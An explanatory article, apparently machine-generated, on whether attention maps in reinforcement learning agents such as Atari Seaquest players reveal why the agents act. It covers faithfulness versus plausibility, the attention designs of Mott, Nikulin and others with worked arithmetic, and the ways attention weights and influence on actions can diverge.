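# Do attention maps show why a reinforcement learning agent acts?

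## What does an agent's attention map show, and what would make it an explanation?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more of them. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, drive simulated cars and control robots. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network. Even a modest Atari-playing network has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the agent chose a particular action.

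Some of these networks contain an attention layer, which multiplies the information from each part of the input by a weight before passing it on. Researchers can draw those weights over the image that the agent received to make an attention map, a heatmap that might be bright over a ball or an enemy. They disagree about whether the bright patches show the agent's reasons for acting. Understanding the disagreement takes some background on agents, attention weights and what counts as an explanation.

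### An agent and its game

In the Atari 2600 game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots at fish and other enemies, and watches a bar at the bottom of the screen that shows how much oxygen is left. When the bar runs low, the submarine must surface for air or the crew suffocates. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) describes an agent that plays Seaquest by choosing from 18 actions, and maps the agent's attention over the fish and the oxygen bar. The agent receives the pixels and the reward, but nobody tells it which pixels are a fish or what the bar is for.

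Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r and a new state. Its policy, written π, is the function that picks the action. In practice the policy is often a neural network that gives every action a probability, π(a|s). Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

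return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ sets how quickly the value of a reward shrinks with delay. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives in a hundred steps is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

Many agents also compute a value estimate, V(s), a forecast of the return from the current state if the agent keeps following its policy. A submarine deep under water with an almost empty oxygen bar should have a low value estimate. A related quantity, Q(s, a), forecasts the return after a particular action. One network often produces both the policy and the value estimate from the same internal information, so a bright patch over the score display in a heatmap may mark information used for the value estimate that has little to do with the next move.

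The agent sees only an observation, the usual term for partial information about the game's state (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The console stores the oxygen level in memory as a number, and the agent sees it as a strip of coloured pixels. An experimenter can therefore repaint the strip without changing the oxygen level, or change the oxygen level and let the game repaint the strip, and these two experiments test different things.

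### Attention as a weighted average

Most of these agents use "soft" attention, in which the attention layer takes information from every location, in varying amounts. Hard attention samples a location and drops the rest. The earlier layers of the network turn the frame into a grid of locations, each with two lists of numbers, a key and a value. This "value" is unrelated to the value estimate above. Another part of the network produces a third list, the query, which has the same length as a key.

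The layer then does three things. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one score per location. It runs the scores through a function called the softmax, which makes them positive and scales them so that they sum to one. These are the attention weights. Finally it averages the values, using the weights. For a query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

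output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Suppose the Seaquest screen had only three locations, showing a fish, the oxygen bar and empty water. Let the query be (2, 1) and each value be a single number.

| Location | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| Oxygen bar | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Empty water | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.00 |
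| Sum | | | 11.11 | 1.000 | | 7.14 |

The layer passes on 7.14, and the attention map is the column of weights, which is bright over the fish, dim over the bar and nearly dark over the water. Real layers differ mainly in size. The Atari agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) averages over a grid of 540 locations using four queries at once, so each frame has four maps.

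If only the query changes, to (2, 3), the bar's score rises from 1 to 3 and its weight from 0.245 to about 0.71. The fish's weight drops from 0.665 to about 0.26, although its key, value and score are unchanged. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so when a patch dims from one frame to the next, the cause may be elsewhere on the screen.

The calculation in the table also stops before the agent has action probabilities. Further layers turn the 7.14 into those probabilities, and it may affect them a lot or hardly at all. The attention weights are computed before those layers run, so they reflect nothing about the action except through training, which shaped all the layers together to increase reward.

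### Four families of saliency map

An attention map is one kind of saliency map, the general name for a heatmap of how important the parts of an input are supposed to be. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, sort the saliency maps in reinforcement learning into four families:

- A gradient map (Atrey and colleagues say "Jacobian") shows how strongly the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
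- A perturbation map shows how far the output moves when someone blurs or otherwise spoils a small region of the image.
- An object map does the same with whole objects, by masking the fish or the submarine and recording the change in the Q-values.
- An attention map shows the weights of an attention layer inside the network.

Authors group these methods slightly differently. Saulières classifies object masks as a perturbation method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate category for a technique that distributes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The paper also uses "attention" for whatever any type of saliency map highlights, a common usage in this literature that can confuse readers. Attention layers are the most common source of saliency maps.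 Among works published up to 2024, Saulières counts 15 that use them, 10 that use perturbation and 7 that use gradients.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes post-hoc saliency, which researchers compute on a finished network, from built-in saliency, which comes from a part of the network itself. Attention maps are usually built-in, while gradient, perturbation and object maps are usually post-hoc. People often count this in favour of attention, since a built-in map shows numbers that the network computed with. The disadvantage, which this comparison tends to hide, is that an attention map records an intermediate step without taking the output into account. The other three kinds of map measure, well or badly, how the output responds to changes in the input.

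### Faithful and plausible

Much of the confusion about whether an attention map explains an agent's actions comes from mixing up two standards, which research on language has separated most clearly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false account of how it was produced.

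Useful explanations can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers, so better human performance is no evidence of faithfulness. They argue that human approval is no evidence either, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

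In Seaquest, anyone who knows the rules will find a heatmap over a nearly empty oxygen bar convincing, because a sensible player would look there. That conviction comes from knowing the game, and it would be just as strong if the network did not use the bar at all.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that attention needs checking as an explanation even though it is built into the network. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same checks as any post-hoc method, and they name attention as a case where such checks had already raised doubts. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), which covers attention research across deep learning, still described the use of attention for interpretation as an open discussion.

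Jacovi and Goldberg admit that "how the model arrived at its output" is hard to measure, and later work has tended to replace it with something more testable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions (deliberate changes made to see what happens) and a margin of error. The importance scores must predict, within that margin, what the interventions do to the output, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model saw in training or that its training otherwise prepared it for. The second condition matters because blacking out part of the screen may produce an image unlike any the agent has ever received, and its response to such an image may reveal little about ordinary play.

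Under this definition, an explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg had also called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no test, because any explanation simplifies and a critic can always find an input where the simplification is wrong. An attention map might be faithful enough for one game but not another, or for most frames of a game but not the crucial ones.

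### Access, dependence and reason

One heatmap can support claims of very different strength. Nikulin and colleagues trained an agent with an attention layer on Seaquest and published frames in which attention gathers around the oxygen bar as it nears empty. In their interpretation, the agent has learned to attend to the bar, and the submarine responds by rising to refill its air. That interpretation contains at least three separate claims.

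**Access** is the claim that the network read information from the region. The map itself is good evidence for this, because a high weight on the bar's location means that the layer multiplied the numbers stored there by a large factor and passed them on. One still has to check that the location on the network's grid corresponds to the bar and not to its surroundings, but one can do so from the network's construction, without watching the agent play.

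**Dependence** is the claim that the action would change if the region did. The map can't establish this, even if the submarine rises while the map is bright over the bar. An agent that had learned to surface after a fixed number of steps would show the same pattern, since the bar is always low by then. Testing dependence requires an intervention. A researcher can take a frame with a nearly empty bar, paint in a full one, leave every other pixel alone, and compare the two probabilities of moving up. If the probability falls sharply, the action depended on the bar, at least in that frame. If it hardly changes, the bar had little effect on the decision, even though the map was bright there. Painting in a full bar is a better test than deleting the bar, because the agent has seen many full bars in training and perhaps never a missing one.

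**Reason** is the claim that the agent acted because of the object or relation that the region shows, for example, that it went up because it was short of oxygen. This requires the agent to respond to the oxygen level itself, though not to have thoughts about air. An agent that depends on the oxygen bar's pixels might instead be responding to a patch of one colour in one corner of the screen, and ignore the same information drawn differently. Or it might use the bar as a clock. The bar shrinks as time passes, Atari games are highly predictable, and Mott and colleagues remark that enemies in Seaquest follow a very specific pattern, so an agent could use the bar's length to track how far it has got in a memorised routine. To test this, someone could set the bar to three-quarters and then to half. Neither level calls for surfacing, so an agent that responds to a shortage of air should steer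 and shoot much as before, while an agent that uses the bar as a clock should skip to another part of its routine.

Settling a claim of this kind takes a hypothesis specific enough to fail, then a series of experiments, preferably including changes to the game itself and not just to the picture. Atrey and colleagues propose a template for the hypothesis: a certain concept is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Seaquest, the hypothesis could be that the oxygen bar is salient, therefore the agent has learned to recognise low oxygen, which results in surfacing before the air runs out. Any part of this could be false. The last part was false for another Seaquest agent, which died of suffocation more often than of collisions, according to 2018 work by Christian Rupprecht and colleagues that Atrey and colleagues quote.

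Treating a heatmap as an explanation also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg point out but do not endorse. Reasons for acting in a game are seldom independent. A low oxygen bar matters more when the submarine is deep, and a fish overhead matters more when the submarine has to go up. A map with one brightness per location can mark the bar, the submarine and the fish, but it can't show that they mattered in combination.

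Even so, authors readily infer why an agent acted from the information it had access to. Atrey and colleagues surveyed published claims based on saliency maps and found nine that relied on attention maps. Eight of the nine offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and according to the survey, none of those eight came with an experiment to test it.

### The dispute

Mott and colleagues write that their agent's attention output allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent to select its actions", though they grant that the maps may leave out part of the story of a decision. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) goes further, describing attention maps as a way to visualise how every region of an image influenced the output. Atrey and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that saliency maps "cannot be trusted to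 reflect causal relationships between semantic concepts and agent behavior". They tested gradient, perturbation and object maps, so their conclusion applies to attention maps only by extension. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise attention directly in *Embodied Interpretability*, a study of robot policies, objecting that attention weights indicate where a model focuses without establishing that its actions needed those regions. The claims by Mott and Atrey and their colleagues do not quite contradict each other, because "used" can mean either that the network read the information or that the action depended on it. A sceptic can accept the first meaning. The real disagreement is over the second, and an attention map alone cannot settle whether the action depended on the information.

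## How is attention built into an agent, and why is its map called a side effect?

Mott et al. and Nikulin et al. both built agents that multiply visual information by attention weights. The two networks differ in how they compute the weights and what they do with the results, so a bright patch doesn't mean exactly the same thing on both agents' maps. How attention is built into an agent also matters to the common complaint that such maps are a mere side effect of training. That complaint is partly about how the networks learn and partly about what the weights do after training.

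### Four queries per frame

The agent that Mott and colleagues built receives a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Its first layers are convolutional, which means that each one slides a small window over the image and applies the same calculation at every position. They output a grid of 27 rows and 20 columns, the 540 locations mentioned earlier, with a list of numbers at each location. The next layer, a convolutional LSTM, keeps a memory at each location and updates it with every frame, so the grid can also hold information about movement.

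Each location now has 128 numbers. The network uses 8 of them as the key and the other 120 as the value, and it appends to both the same 64 numbers, which encode the location's position and never change. Mott and colleagues call these 64 numbers the spatial basis. Each is a product of two waves, one running down the screen and one running across it. For row i and column j of a grid with h rows and w columns, a typical entry is

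cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w)

where u and v set how fast the waves oscillate. Waves of several speeds together identify a position, much as the hands of a clock together identify a time. The agent needs them because the attention layer adds up the values from all locations, and a sum comes out the same whatever the order of its terms. Without the spatial basis, the output might indicate a fish but carry little information about where the fish is.

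The queries come from a second recurrent network, which also produces the action. Three small layers turn this network's state from the previous time step into four queries of 72 numbers each. The network therefore computes its queries before it processes the new frame, although earlier frames have influenced them. Eight of the numbers in each query are compared with the content part of each key, and the other 64 with the position part. Large numbers in the content part make a query pick out a kind of thing, such as an enemy, wherever it is, while large numbers in the position part make it pick out a place, whatever is there. Most combinations of the two are also possible.

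Each query produces its own softmax weights and its own weighted average, which Mott and colleagues call an answer. The four answers contain 736 numbers in total, compared with 100,800 in the frame. The recurrent network takes the answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and produces the action probabilities and the value estimate. The new frame can therefore affect the action only through the four answers, which makes the attention layer a bottleneck.

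Mott and colleagues draw the maps by laying each query's softmax weights over the frame. The maps leave out the values that the weights multiply.

Mott and colleagues also trained two simpler variants on seven games. One used the same queries in every frame, and the other had no queries and weighted each location by the size of its key. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the original agent had a median score of 541.1%, and the variants had 274.7% and 274.5%. The variants did better than the original only on Seaquest. All three agents have attention weights that could be drawn as a map, and the reason to prefer the original was that it played better.

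### A gate in place of an average

Nikulin and colleagues start from a standard Atari network. Its three convolutional layers turn a stack of four greyscale images, each 84 by 84 pixels, into a grid of 7 by 7 locations. A fully connected layer then combines all the numbers on the grid. Between the two, Nikulin and colleagues insert a small module called FLS, for "free-lunch saliency". The module computes a score x for each location and converts it into a weight with a function called SoftPlus:

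weight = ln(1 + eˣ)

The network has no queries. It multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight and passes them to the fully connected layer without adding the locations together. SoftPlus computes each weight from that location's score alone, so the weights need not sum to one. In the Seaquest example from the previous section, the fish, the oxygen bar and the empty water had scores of 2, 1 and 0, which SoftPlus turns into weights of 2.13, 1.31 and 0.69. If the bar's score rises to 3, its weight rises to 3.05 and the fish's weight stays at 2.13, whereas the softmax cut the fish's weight from 0.665 to 0.26. A patch therefore dims on this kind of map only when its own score falls.

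However, a score of zero still lets much of the information through. The module needs a strongly negative score to block most of the information from a location (a score of −3 gives a weight of 0.05). All visual information passes through the gate, as it does through the attention layer of Mott and colleagues, but this gate can stay open at every location at once.

The same weights can produce three rather different maps, depending on how they are drawn. Each of the 49 locations summarises a patch 36 pixels wide, nearly half the width of the image. Nikulin and colleagues paint the whole patch with a brightness proportional to the location's weight and add up overlapping patches, which produces broad blobs. They describe this as a compromise. The alternatives are to stretch the 7-by-7 grid over the image, or to calculate how the weights respond to each pixel, which they consider mathematically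 sounder but extremely noisy. The design with standard convolutional layers is called Sparse FLS. Their second design, Dense FLS, has layers with smaller patches and produces much crisper maps.

### Earlier and later designs

Atari agents used attention some years before these two designs. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) added it to a network that estimates Q-values. The network, DARQN, weights 49 locations with a softmax, adds them up and passes the sum to a recurrent layer. One aim was to make the network smaller, and on Seaquest it had 845,171 parameters, compared with about 1.69 million in the standard network. A further benefit was being able to see where the agent's attention fell. *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) also trained actions and attention together. *Multi-focus Attention Network for Efficient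 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used several attention layers at once to speed up learning.

DARQN's attention maps can look sensible even when the agent plays badly. On Seaquest, its best average score was 7,263, against 1,284 for the standard network. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, it scored 11, against 241. Yet in Breakout frames published by Sorokin and colleagues, the same agent's attention follows the ball's path. The agent may well have depended on the ball and used it badly, but someone shown only the maps would hardly have guessed that it played so poorly.

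In 2018 Yang and colleagues added an attention module to Rainbow, a stronger Q-learning agent, and called the result RS-Rainbow. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues rebuilt the design at an AI Safety Camp in May 2019. They report that Yang and colleagues drew only the patch behind the strongest attention weight.

A single attention map can mix up the information used for the next action with the information used for the value estimate. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) set out to separate the two in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network, Mask-Attention A3C, splits into a policy branch and a value branch after its shared early layers, and each branch has its own mask of weights between 0 and 1. They write that the masks express the "judgment reason" behind each output. The separate masks make it clearer which output a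 region was read for, but they still don't show that the output depended on that region.

In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) try to make the location of the bright patches more accurate. In most of these networks the convolutional windows overlap, so several locations on the grid can contain information about the same object. Enlarging the grid to the size of the screen can then put a bright patch beside the object instead of on it. Their Interpretable Feature Extractor computes the attention weights after layers whose windows do not overlap, then passes the weighted features through ordinary overlapping layers. They kept both kinds of layer because an agent with only the non-overlapping ones scored worse.

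This improves the evidence for access. Pham and Cangelosi also blame the spatial problem for maps in Mott and colleagues' agent that are hard to understand even where the agent plays reasonably well. That is one possible cause. Another is that the agent used information a person would not think to use, in which case a tidier map would be less accurate.

| Design | How it computes the weights | What happens to the weighted features | What the map shows |
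|---|---|---|---|
| DARQN, Sorokin and colleagues | Softmax, from the features and the network's memory | Added over locations | The weights, enlarged through layers that mirror the convolutional ones |
| Four-query agent, Mott and colleagues | Softmax, from queries and keys | Added over locations, once per query | Four sets of weights |
| Sparse and Dense FLS, Nikulin and colleagues | SoftPlus | Kept apart in Sparse, added in Dense | The patch behind each location, painted by weight |
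| Mask-Attention A3C, Itaya and colleagues | A separate score between 0 and 1 per location | Kept apart | One mask for the policy, one for the value estimate |
| Interpretable Feature Extractor, Pham and Cangelosi | Softmax | Kept apart, then processed by ordinary convolutional layers | One set of weights, enlarged |

For all their differences, these designs have enough in common for one argument to apply to all of them.

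### A free lunch

The phrase "side effect" comes from Nikulin and colleagues, who mean it as praise when they write that their network "learns visualizations as a side effect of training". They had observed that agents with built-in interpretability often earn lower rewards, so researchers had to choose between an agent that played well and one they could inspect. A map produced by ordinary training, with no loss of reward, would be the "free lunch" in their title.

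To see whether it was free, they trained five agents of each type on each of six games and had every agent play 8,192 times. The average scores were:

| Game | Standard network | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
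| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

Sparse FLS plays about as well as the standard network. Its large lead on Space Invaders is weak evidence that it plays better, because the standard deviation there was 13,230. Breakout runs out of bricks at 864 points, which keeps the scores of good agents close together, so Nikulin and colleagues also tested the agents on a version in which the bricks kept coming back. The averages were still close, at 652 for the standard network and 663 for Sparse FLS.

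Dense FLS, the design with the crisp maps, scored below the standard network on every game except Ms. Pac-Man. Sparse FLS avoids this loss, but its maps are coarse. Attention itself may not be the cause of Dense FLS's lower scores. Dense FLS has to sum its features over all locations to fit in a graphics processor's memory, and when Nikulin and colleagues made Sparse FLS do the same, its average score fell on all six games. They suspect that summing discards information about where things are, such as the ball and paddle in Breakout. The spatial basis in Mott and colleagues' design addresses this problem, and Nikulin and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy but did not try it. An attention layer evidently need not make an agent play worse, since Mott and colleagues report a median score of 407.1% of human level over 57 games, against 284.5% for the better of two comparison networks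 without attention.

### The argument against the map

A critic can accept that the map is a side effect and draw the opposite conclusion from it. No critic seems to have published the argument under that name, but its parts are in the literature. Jacovi and Goldberg supply the demand that built-in explanations pass the same checks as any others, and Zhang and colleagues supply the complaint that attention weights do not establish what a robot's actions needed. The closest statement about reinforcement learning comes from Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, who observe that when only the reward objective guides attention, its "quality and meaning" depend heavily on that objective. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

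1. Training adjusts the attention layer, like the rest of the network, to obtain more reward.
2. Nothing in the training objective compares the attention map with what the action depended on.
3. Therefore, if the map does match what the action depended on, training did not select it for doing so, and the agent's high score is no evidence of a match.

The first premise is easy to check, because the objective is written down in each paper. In the soft-attention version of DARQN, training minimises a single squared error,

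loss = (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The loss is small when the network's forecast for an action agrees with the reward that followed plus the discounted forecast for the next state. Sorokin and colleagues state explicitly that the numbers adjusted to reduce this loss include those of the attention network. Other agents have somewhat different losses, with separate terms for the policy and the value estimate, but these too concern actions and forecasts of reward.

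The second premise is that the objective does not score the map itself. If we double a trained Sparse FLS agent's attention weights over one corner of the screen, and halve the numbers by which the fully connected layer multiplies the features from that corner, the two changes cancel. The agent chooses every action with the same probability as before and earns the same reward, but that corner of the map is twice as bright. The reward therefore does not favor either map. Nikulin and colleagues give a simpler example. If every adjustable number in the FLS module is zero, the module gives each location the same weight, ln 2, or about 0.69. The rest of the network could compensate for this constant, and the agent could play as well as the standard network even though its map would highlight nothing.

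Their experiments also show that an attention layer can help an agent earn much the same reward with maps of very different quality. When they moved the FLS module to just after the first convolutional layer, the scores hardly changed but the maps became less coherent. When they put a module after every convolutional layer, the scores again held up overall, but the combined maps were very blurry.

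Some researchers have added a term for the attention layer to the loss, which might seem to undermine the second premise. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues added a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely the attention spreads. For weights p₁ to pₙ that sum to one,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The penalty is zero when all the attention falls on one location and greatest when it is spread evenly. At a suitable strength, it concentrated the attention into a few peaks without noticeably hurting the scores in most of the games tested. But a concentrated map can still misrepresent why the agent acts. The other additions Nikulin and colleagues propose in their 2019 paper, such as training several attention modules to agree, would also make the map look better without checking it against the action.

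Wu and colleagues use a different extra loss. Their network reconstructs one frame of a game from another, copying only the features that the mask selects. A second term penalises large masks, so the mask ends up covering the parts of the screen that change, which are often the important objects. In one experiment, they trained the mask on frames from random play in three games, froze it, and then trained agents to play each game. The frozen mask helped the agents learn. But because it depends only on the frame, two agents with opposite policies would have identical maps for the same frame. The map may locate the objects in the game very well, but it cannot show why the two agents act differently.

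Training that rewarded a match would have to alter parts of the image, record how the action probabilities changed, and penalise the network when the attention weights failed to predict those changes. None of the designs described here is trained this way, so the second premise holds.

### Unselected, but not idle

The argument shows that attention maps are side effects in the sense that a process produces them although they are not its goal. It does not show that they have no effect of their own, and in these networks they do have one. The weights multiply the information on its way to the action, so changing them can change what the agent does. People often read the conclusion more strongly than the argument supports, because "side effect" can also mean something that has no effect of its own, like the noise of an engine.

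Itaya and colleagues showed that the mask affects how the agent plays by inverting their policy mask. They replaced each weight M with 1 − M, so that bright regions became dark and dark regions bright, and let the trained agents play. With masks in both branches, the average score fell from 640.0 to 1.8 on Breakout and from 6,701.9 to 280.6 on Seaquest. On Ms. Pac-Man it fell from 5,314.1 to 194.4, below the 247.8 scored with random actions. However, inverting the mask sends the later layers combinations of features that they never received in training, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input. And because the test changes the whole mask in every frame, it does not establish, for example, that the Seaquest agent surfaced in a particular frame because of the oxygen bar.

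There is also a reason to expect some match between attention and influence, even though nobody trained for one. Training changes a location's score according to what the change would do to the loss. In a layer that takes a weighted average, a slight rise in location i's score changes the output at the rate

wᵢ(vᵢ − output)

In the Seaquest example, the output was 7.14. Raising the fish's score increases the output at a rate of 0.665 × (10 − 7.14), or 1.90, while raising the oxygen bar's score decreases it at a rate of 1.26. If a higher output would lead to more reward, training will raise the fish's score and lower the bar's. Attention therefore tends to move towards locations that have held useful information, so a match between the attention map and what matters to the agent need not be a coincidence.

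This tendency is unreliable. The formula includes the weight wᵢ as a factor, so a location with a weight near zero gets almost no correction, even if its contents would be valuable. The adjustments also add up over millions of frames, in which attention may have served the value estimate as often as the policy. A tendency that holds on average over training is weak evidence about why the agent took one action in one frame.

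Whether training optimised a map doesn't tell us if the map is faithful. Perturbation maps aren't optimised during training either, but we can trust them to the extent that they measure how the output responds. The entropy penalty deliberately shapes the attention map, but that doesn't show that the action depended on the map's peaks. Even though the network computes with the attention weights, the next layer may multiply the features from a heavily weighted region by almost nothing.

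How well an attention map fits the reasons for an agent's actions still has to be measured for each agent. Mott and colleagues began this by altering both the image and the attention weights of their trained agent. Six years later, Pham and Cangelosi note that the field has no standard benchmark for interpretability, and they base their own claim on how clear and accurate the maps look. Comparison with other methods is also uncommon in the wider field. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières reviews, 55 compare their explanations with another method's.

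## How can attention and influence on the action come apart?

An attention weight is one factor in a long calculation, and an action can depend on factors that the map leaves out. This can happen in several ways, and some may not affect a given agent. Researchers first argued about most of them while studying language models, in a dispute that began in 2019 and was still going in 2026.

### Small weights on large values

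Suppose that an attention layer averages over two locations, and that the submarine in Seaquest surfaces if the output is above 0.3.

| Location | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Oxygen bar | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

The output is 0.59, so the submarine surfaces, and the map is nine times as bright over the fish as over the bar. If we remove the fish's contribution, the output is 0.50 and the submarine still surfaces. If we remove the bar's contribution instead, the output is only 0.09 and the submarine stays down. Some experimenters scale the remaining weight back up to 1 after a removal. The submarine's actions would be the same here, because the output would be 5 without the fish and 0.1 without the bar.

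In a real network each value is a list of numbers, and the next layer multiplies every number on the list by a number of its own. If u is the list of multipliers that feeds some later quantity, location i contributes

wᵢ(u · vᵢ)

and the map shows only wᵢ.

How much this matters in practice depends on how low the weights on the neglected locations are. Mott and colleagues found that their agent scored about as well when they discarded every weight below a tenth of the largest one, which suggests that it got little from the parts of the screen with very low weights. The oxygen bar in the table would be above that cut-off, though, since its weight is a ninth of the fish's.

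### Information that moves before the attention layer

The attention layer's input is a grid that earlier layers compute by combining neighbouring pixels. A bright patch on the attention map can therefore reflect information from pixels outside the patch, although people read it as information from the pixels underneath. We can use the layer sizes in Mott and colleagues' appendix to calculate how far information could travel.

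| Layer | Window | Distance between neighbouring locations | Pixels that one location can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 8 × 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 8 × 8 |
| Second convolutional layer | 4 × 4 locations | 8 pixels | 20 × 20 |
| Convolutional LSTM, new frame only | 3 × 3 locations | 8 pixels | 36 × 36 |

Each window in the second layer spans four locations that are 8 pixels wide and spaced 4 pixels apart, so it covers 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels. The third layer adds two steps of 8 pixels, which brings the width to 36. The grid has a location every 8 pixels, so each location can hold information from a 36 × 36 pixel area, about 20 times as large as its own 8 × 8 square on the map.

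The spread can also grow over time. If the 3-by-3 window applies to the convolutional LSTM's memory as well, as is usual in this kind of layer, information can move one location further in every direction at each step. After k further steps, the width in pixels that one location can draw on is

36 + 16k

The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so a location near the middle could hold information from the full width after 8 steps and from the full height after 11. The agent receives only every fourth frame, and 11 steps therefore span 44 frames, less than a second of play. A location in a corner would need roughly twice as long.

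These figures are for how far information could spread. Nobody measured the spread in the trained agent, which may have learned to keep most information where it came from. The figures could also be too low, because the paper's main text mentions three convolutional layers and the appendix lists two.

Even the potential for mixing makes the map harder to interpret. Mixing weakens the claim that the network read information from a region (access), which seemed the safest of the three claims. A bright patch over empty water may reflect information about an oxygen bar that the agent saw several steps ago. Sparse FLS, the gated network that Nikulin and colleagues built, is less exposed to this problem because it has no recurrent layer. Each location can draw only on its own patch of the four most recent images, and the maps show the whole patch.

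### Routes around the map

In the agent that Mott and colleagues built, only the new frame has to pass through the attention layer to affect the action. The previous action, the previous reward, the queries and the recurrent network's memory of 256 numbers all reach the action by other routes.

That memory lets an agent act on something it attended to earlier. Suppose it checked the oxygen bar ten steps ago and surfaces now, while the map is bright over a fish. Painting a full bar into the current frame would not change the action, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the bar was irrelevant. The experimenter would have to repaint the earlier frames to find that the action depended on it.

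The queries cause a subtler problem, because they come from the same memory that helps to choose the action. The first section described an agent that surfaces after a fixed number of steps. If the same step count also triggered a query for the oxygen bar, the map would highlight the bar every time the submarine surfaced, even though the bar's contents did not affect the decision. Watching more games would not reveal this, since the map would match the action perfectly in all of them.

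Sparse FLS has no memory and no separate inputs for the previous action or reward, so everything it responds to has passed through the gate.

### Brightness without a fixed scale

Sparse FLS has a different weakness, which the previous section illustrated with one corner of the screen: the next layer can cancel a change in the attention weights. The general version takes one line of algebra. Let hᵢ be the features at location i, gᵢ the attention weight there, and Aᵢ the numbers by which the fully connected layer multiplies the features from that location. With b as a constant, the layer computes

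Σᵢ Aᵢgᵢhᵢ + b

Now multiply each gᵢ by any positive number cᵢ, and divide Aᵢ by the same number:

Σᵢ (Aᵢ/cᵢ)(cᵢgᵢ)hᵢ + b = Σᵢ Aᵢgᵢhᵢ + b

Every later quantity in the network stays the same, so the policy does too, but the map has a new pattern. With 49 locations we can choose 49 factors, so we could give the map any pattern we liked in any single frame.

However, the Aᵢ are fixed once training is over, so the rescaling must multiply the map in every frame by the same pattern of factors. This can change whether the bar is brighter than the fish, but if the bar is three times as bright as it was a second ago, rescaling leaves that ratio unchanged. Changes over time at one location are therefore better evidence than comparisons between two locations in the same frame.

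A trained gate also has less freedom than the algebra suggests. The FLS module applies the same calculation at every location, so it has no separate factor for each one. It could come close to having one for the oxygen bar, because the bar always appears in the same place and the module could learn to recognise it. It could hardly do so for fish, which swim through many locations. Dividing the next layer's numbers in all of those locations would also shrink the signal from everything else that passes through.

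Multiplying every attention weight on the screen by the same factor is easy, but it leaves their relative brightness unchanged. Nikulin and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced the natural logarithm in the gate with a base-2 logarithm, which makes every weight 1.44 times as large for the same attention score. Agents trained this way played about as well as before. Forcing the weights to sum to one would remove the factor, but when they tried it, the average game score fell on five of the six games.

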